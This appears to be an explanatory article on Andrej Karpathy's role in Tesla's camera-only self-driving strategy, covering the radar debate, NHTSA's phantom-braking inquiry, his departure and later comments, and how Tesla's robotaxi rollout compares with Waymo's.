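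At CVPR, Karpathy called high-definition maps "unscalable" because someone has to survey every road and keep the survey up to date, while a car that interprets each junction afresh could in principle drive anywhere. He treated lidar and such maps as one package, but a car can use lidar to detect obstacles without any map. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who has worked on self-driving with cameras, told IEEE Spectrum that a car with a map only has to deal with whatever differs from it. Karpathy had told the CVPR audience that with a large, clean and diverse dataset and a large network, "success is guaranteed", but Pollefeys said that going from a system that mostly works to one that almost never errs by adding data was "doomed to fail".

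The argument about radar was different, since Tesla already had the sensor. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop* (2021) quotes Karpathy as saying that vision had become something like 100 times better and that radar was now contributing noise. Statistics supports only half of this. If two sensors make independent random errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average of their readings has the error

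σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

When σ₂ is 100 times σ₁, the second sensor reduces the error by about 0.005 per cent. That hardly justifies the price of a radar, but it does no harm. Radar makes the result worse only if the software relies on it when it shouldn't.

*Tesla Vision*, a viewer's notes on the talk, lists false slowdowns at bridges and strong echoes from manhole covers. Suppose each of two sensors misses one obstacle in 1,000, independently of the other. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss only one in a million, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both. A car that waits for both to agree will avoid most false alarms but miss nearly two obstacles in 1,000. Karpathy quoted Musk's question about which sensor to believe when they disagree. Pollefeys answered that three different kinds of sensor are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

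Some of Tesla's own engineers agreed with the critics. According to a December 2021 New York Times investigation (reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Inside Tesla as Elon Musk pushed an unflinching vision for self-driving cars*), they argued for pairing cameras with radar and other sensors, which work better than cameras in heavy rain, snow and bright sunshine. Tesla had worked on its own radar, and three people from that project said Musk repeatedly answered that humans drive with their eyes.

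Karpathy reported that the new system had higher precision (fewer of its detections were false) and higher recall (it missed fewer real objects) than the old one with radar. Outsiders could not check this because Tesla did not publish the recordings, the labels or the results of any test that another laboratory could repeat. The crash figures in the viewer's notes also could not show whether the new system was better. They gave the old system's rate as one crash per 5 million miles, and the new one had covered 1.7 million miles on Autopilot. At the old rate, that distance would produce about a third of a crash. Even a system that crashed twice as often would have had an even chance of covering it without a crash.

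### The inquiry into unexpected braking

Evidence from outside Tesla came from owners of the new cars, who began to complain in late 2021 of "phantom braking", in which the car slows sharply on an open road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry on 16 February 2022. Its *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. NHTSA had received more than 750 complaints by the time it sent Tesla its questions that spring, according to Fox Business' *Over 750 Tesla drivers report phantom braking when using driving automation systems*.

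NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, after more than four years, without requiring any action from Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla's own records. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the car typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, and the investigators found no collisions.

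NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This does not show that the change caused the braking, and complaints also rose when the subject was in the news. But shadows can mislead a camera network and do not affect radar, so Tesla may have replaced one source of false braking, radar echoes from bridges, with another.

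Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, while Karpathy was still there. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited the low hazard to drivers as a reason for closing the case, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

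## His departure, his later comments and how Tesla's approach has fared

Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI, announced a sabbatical on 27 March 2022, after almost five years at the company. He wrote that he already missed the work and looked forward to coming back. Tesla was taking on more AI work at the time. *Musk wants to start selling Tesla's A.I.-powered humanoid robot next year* (Hetzner, 2022) reports that Musk was talking that weekend about selling a humanoid robot, Optimus, as early as 2023.

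He resigned on 13 July, the month he had planned to return. Jin (2022) reported in *Tesla's high-profile Autopilot executive departs* that he gave no reason. He said he had "no concrete plans" beyond returning to technical work in AI, open source and education (Transport Topics, *Tesla Autopilot Chief Karpathy to Depart*). Musk thanked him and said it had been an honour to work with him. Ashok Elluswamy and Milan Kovac took over his duties.

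FSD still needed a supervising driver. It cost $12,000, and Hetzner put the share of American buyers who paid for it at 14 per cent, down from 50 per cent at the end of 2019. Tesla had spent at least a year trying to merge its motorway and city-street software into one program, version 11. When the resignation became public, Musk said version 11 would come "hopefully end of next month".

Two weeks earlier, Tesla had cut its labelling staff. Ludlow and Hull (2022), in *Tesla lays off about 200 Autopilot workers and closes a California office*, reported the dismissals in late June, and Science Times (2022) cited a state filing that listed 229 layoffs. A year before, Tesla had employed more than 1,000 labellers. Auto-labelling may have made some of them unnecessary, but Musk was also cutting staff in other departments.

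### Why he left

Karpathy explained his reasons for leaving in an October 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis*, only two people at Tesla were training neural networks when he arrived, using a workstation under a desk. By the end he spent most of his days in meetings, growing the organisation and setting its strategy. He thought he was "okay at it", but Teslarati quotes him as saying it was not what he fundamentally enjoyed. He added that he might return to Tesla to work on Optimus or artificial general intelligence, and Musk replied that he would always be welcome.

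The investor Gary Black argued that Karpathy would not have left if FSD had been close to driving without supervision. Kahn (2022), in *Tesla's A.I. boss is out*, also saw his departure as a bad sign for Musk's promises. Electrek's *Andrej Karpathy considers coming back to Tesla to work on Optimus* suggested that he had another reason for leaving, because Tesla would surely have found him an engineering post without the meetings.

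Black was right that FSD was not close, but the resignation was weak evidence of that. Karpathy's later career fits his own explanation for leaving. He returned to OpenAI in 2023 for about a year, then started an education company, and in May 2026 joined the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* reports that he was to start a team there that uses the company's Claude models to speed up research on training their successors.

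### The hidden cost of sensors

In the Fridman interview Karpathy also defended Tesla's removal of radar and, that autumn, of the ultrasonic parking sensors. In 2021 he had argued that radar added noise, but now he talked mostly about the money and work that extra sensors require, as Templeton (2022) recounts in *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*. Each sensor, he said, has to be bought and calibrated, and the software has to be adapted when the supplier changes the part. Its readings also need their own storage and processing, and all this takes engineers away from improving the cameras' networks. He predicted that other companies would eventually drop lidar too.

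The argument is strongest for a company that sells cars to the public. Templeton estimates that every dollar of parts adds two to five dollars to a car's list price, so a $200 radar would add $400 to $1,000. A robotaxi spreads the expense over far more driving. If lidar adds $10,000 to a vehicle that covers 300,000 miles, it costs about 3 cents a mile. Jesse Levinson, co-founder of the robotaxi company Zoox, told Templeton that extra sensors add work and noise, but that good software can handle both.

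Templeton's main objection was that lidar could already detect many kinds of obstacle reliably enough for people to trust it with their lives, while nobody knew when cameras would. He argued that a simpler system has no advantage over a complicated one that works until it works too. He pointed out that Autopilot's top speed was still lower than before a year after losing radar, and that new cars without ultrasonic sensors had lost most of their parking functions. He also argued that Karpathy's point about fleet data supported the use of detailed maps. If millions of cars interpret the road as they drive, they can build a detailed map and keep it current, so there is little reason to throw that information away.

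### A software problem and a hardware problem

By September 2024 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without drivers and Tesla was not, but Karpathy said on the podcast No Priors that Tesla was ahead. According to Business Insider, he reasoned that Tesla's remaining problem was software while Waymo's was hardware, and that software problems are much easier. Each car Waymo added was expensive to build and equip, while Tesla had already sold millions of cars with cameras and could in principle send them all better software overnight.

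However, a car can only use the new program if its computer can run it. Tesla had upgraded its cars' AI computer twice since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2026, one of the five most popular shareholder questions for Tesla's earnings call was what would happen to cars with the 2019 computer, known as HW3. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company did not answer it. So Tesla also has a hardware problem, in some of the cars that were supposed to be its advantage. Waymo's hardware problem, the cost of its sensors, may shrink, because sensors tend to get cheaper.

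### The march of nines

Karpathy sounded more cautious about the technology in his June 2025 talk at Y Combinator. He recalled riding around Palo Alto for about 30 minutes in 2013 in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The car needed no intervention, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, he said, "we haven't actually solved the problem" (Electrek, 2025). One perfect ride is poor evidence, since a car that fails on one ride in ten will still complete most demonstrations perfectly.

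He explained the delay in October 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In what he called a "march of nines", a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has the first nine, 99 per cent is the second, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. In other words, the same effort always removes nine-tenths of the failures that remain. At Waymo's current volume of about half a million rides a week, the numbers look like this:

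| Success per ride | Failures a week | Rides needed to observe 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 50 | 1 million |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 million |

A failure here need not be a crash. It might be a car that stops and blocks a junction.

Karpathy guessed that his team had gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, two more would take between three and five years. His rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is an impression from experience, and the last column of the table gives a reason to doubt it. Engineers need examples of failures to fix them, and failures become ten times rarer with each nine. At half a million rides a week, collecting 100 failures at the fifth nine takes 20 weeks.

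This is also the best argument for Tesla's large fleet. If 1.3 million cars each made one trip a day with FSD, they would complete 10 million trips in eight days. But a supervising driver often takes over before anyone can tell whether the software would have failed, so the recordings are harder to interpret.

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was "not even near done". By "done" he meant driving at such a scale that people no longer need a licence. He thought Waymo had few cars because they did not yet pay for themselves, and that its empty driver's seats were a little deceptive, since staff in remote centres help the cars. He suspected that Waymo avoided areas with poor phone signal, but immediately admitted that he knew nothing about its technology and was "just making stuff up". He said Tesla's strategy was more scalable.

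His opinion of Tesla deserves some caution, because he was judging a system he had built and a prediction he had already made in public. He did not mention owning shares in either company during that conversation. Google, whose parent company owns Waymo, is a large investor in his present employer, Anthropic, but he gave all these interviews before he took the job.

### One network from camera to steering

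After Karpathy left, Tesla took his Software 2.0 idea further than he had there. Version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced most of the hand-written planner with a neural network. TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese-language history of FSD, reports a reduction from 300,000 lines of code to 2,000.

The error signal could now travel back from the steering to the perception network, which the C++ code had prevented. Call the camera images x, the perception network f with weights θ, and the driving network g. The system's action is

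a = g(f(x; θ))

and if L measures how far that action differs from a good driver's, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂a · ∂g/∂f · ∂f/∂θ

The middle term is usually unavailable if g is hand-written code. If g is a network, training can use a steering error to adjust the weights that interpret the image. The perception network can then pass on whatever helps the car drive, including cues that nobody labeled.

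Elluswamy described the current version at the CVPR conference in June 2026. His slides appear in a Chinese write-up by 天天值得买 (2026), in *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*. The network receives 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, at 36 images a second and 5 million pixels an image. Divided into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the video comes to

7 × 36 × 30 × 5,000,000 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion patches

which Elluswamy rounded up to 2 billion pieces of input. The output is two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so many inputs and so few outputs, a network can easily latch on to a coincidence in its examples, and Elluswamy's remedy was more data from the fleet. To explain why Tesla no longer writes rules, he used a puddle. Whether to drive through it or swerve briefly over the centre line depends on its size, the road surface and the oncoming traffic, and no programmer can list every combination.

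Tesla has kept part of Karpathy's multi-task design. Besides the two driving commands, the network predicts nearby objects, road edges, traffic signals and an explanation in words. In one example, the explanation was that roadworks blocked the route and a detour sign pointed left. Engineers can use these outputs to look for mistakes, but they can't be sure the steering depended on them. A network could detect a pedestrian correctly and still steer badly for another reason.

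### From a million robotaxis to a few hundred

At Autonomy Day in 2019, where Karpathy explained the data engine, Musk predicted a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. Tesla's first public robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars with a safety monitor in each, as Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes. Ten months later, Electrek (2026) wrote that staff often watched from outside the car during the few rides Tesla called unsupervised.

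Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, in early September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*). TMTPost reports that Tesla had registered 476 robotaxis in Texas by 22 September. Only 67 were Cybercabs and the rest were Model Ys. Remote operators can intervene, so Karpathy's remark about Waymo's hidden staff applies to Tesla too.

Customers who bought FSD are still waiting to use it without supervision. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data first, and in April he guessed that customers would get it in the fourth quarter, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026). Elluswamy's June slides showed that Tesla had passed that mark, with 10.8 billion miles, yet the date slipped again. Huang (2026) noted in *Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality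 check* that Musk had become more cautious about robotaxis by the summer.

On 21 October Elluswamy gave the second quarter of 2027 as the new date for unsupervised FSD. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, explains that owners would at first only be able to add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet. At the time, the fleet served six metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones, on slow routes that largely avoided motorways. In the San Francisco Bay Area each car still had a safety driver.

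### Is the camera approach working?

Tesla's supporters can point out that cars with cameras and no lidar now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Some of Karpathy's critics thought more data would never achieve this. About 1.3 million Teslas in North America, China and several other countries can also use supervised FSD on roads that Tesla never surveyed with lidar. This bears out Karpathy's claim that a camera-based system can cope with unfamiliar streets, as long as a driver is there to correct it.

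Tesla's safety figures are less convincing. Elluswamy's slides gave one major collision per 2.9 million miles off the motorway with supervised FSD, against one per 505,000 miles for the average American driver. That is nearly six times as many miles per collision, but the FSD figure measures the software and an attentive driver together, and owners choose when to switch FSD on.

Tesla's driverless cars have not driven far enough to show whether they are safer than average drivers. By October they had covered nearly 2 million miles. Average drivers would have about four major collisions in that distance, according to the same figures. Even if Tesla's cars were no safer than average, they would have roughly a one in four chance of having two or fewer by luck.

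Waymo's record is much longer. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put its lead at 200 million miles in September. In its own analyses, Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over comparable distances, and luck can hardly explain a large difference over so many miles.

Tesla's choice of slow routes may reflect the limits of its cameras. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

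s = v² / (2 × 6)

metres to stop, which is about 15 metres at 30 miles an hour and 82 at 70. Errors in estimating distance from an image also grow quickly with distance, so motorways demand the most of cameras where they are weakest. Tesla has not given this as its reason, and it may simply want to keep early mistakes from being fatal.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, conditions that can impair cameras. A year later it opened another, into reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Lidar might have helped in some of the crashes in the first inquiry, but it would not have helped a car tell a red light from a green one.

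Waymo's lead doesn't prove that driverless cars need lidar. Waymo started years earlier and aimed to build a driverless taxi, while Tesla was selling driver assistance, and neither company has published a test of the same software with and without the extra sensors. According to Templeton, the teams using lidar expected in 2022 to take the lead in robotaxis while Tesla was still selling driver assistance, and Waymo has since taken it. Karpathy's forecast concerned which approach would eventually spread furthest, and Tesla can't confirm it while its driverless cars stay inside small zones.
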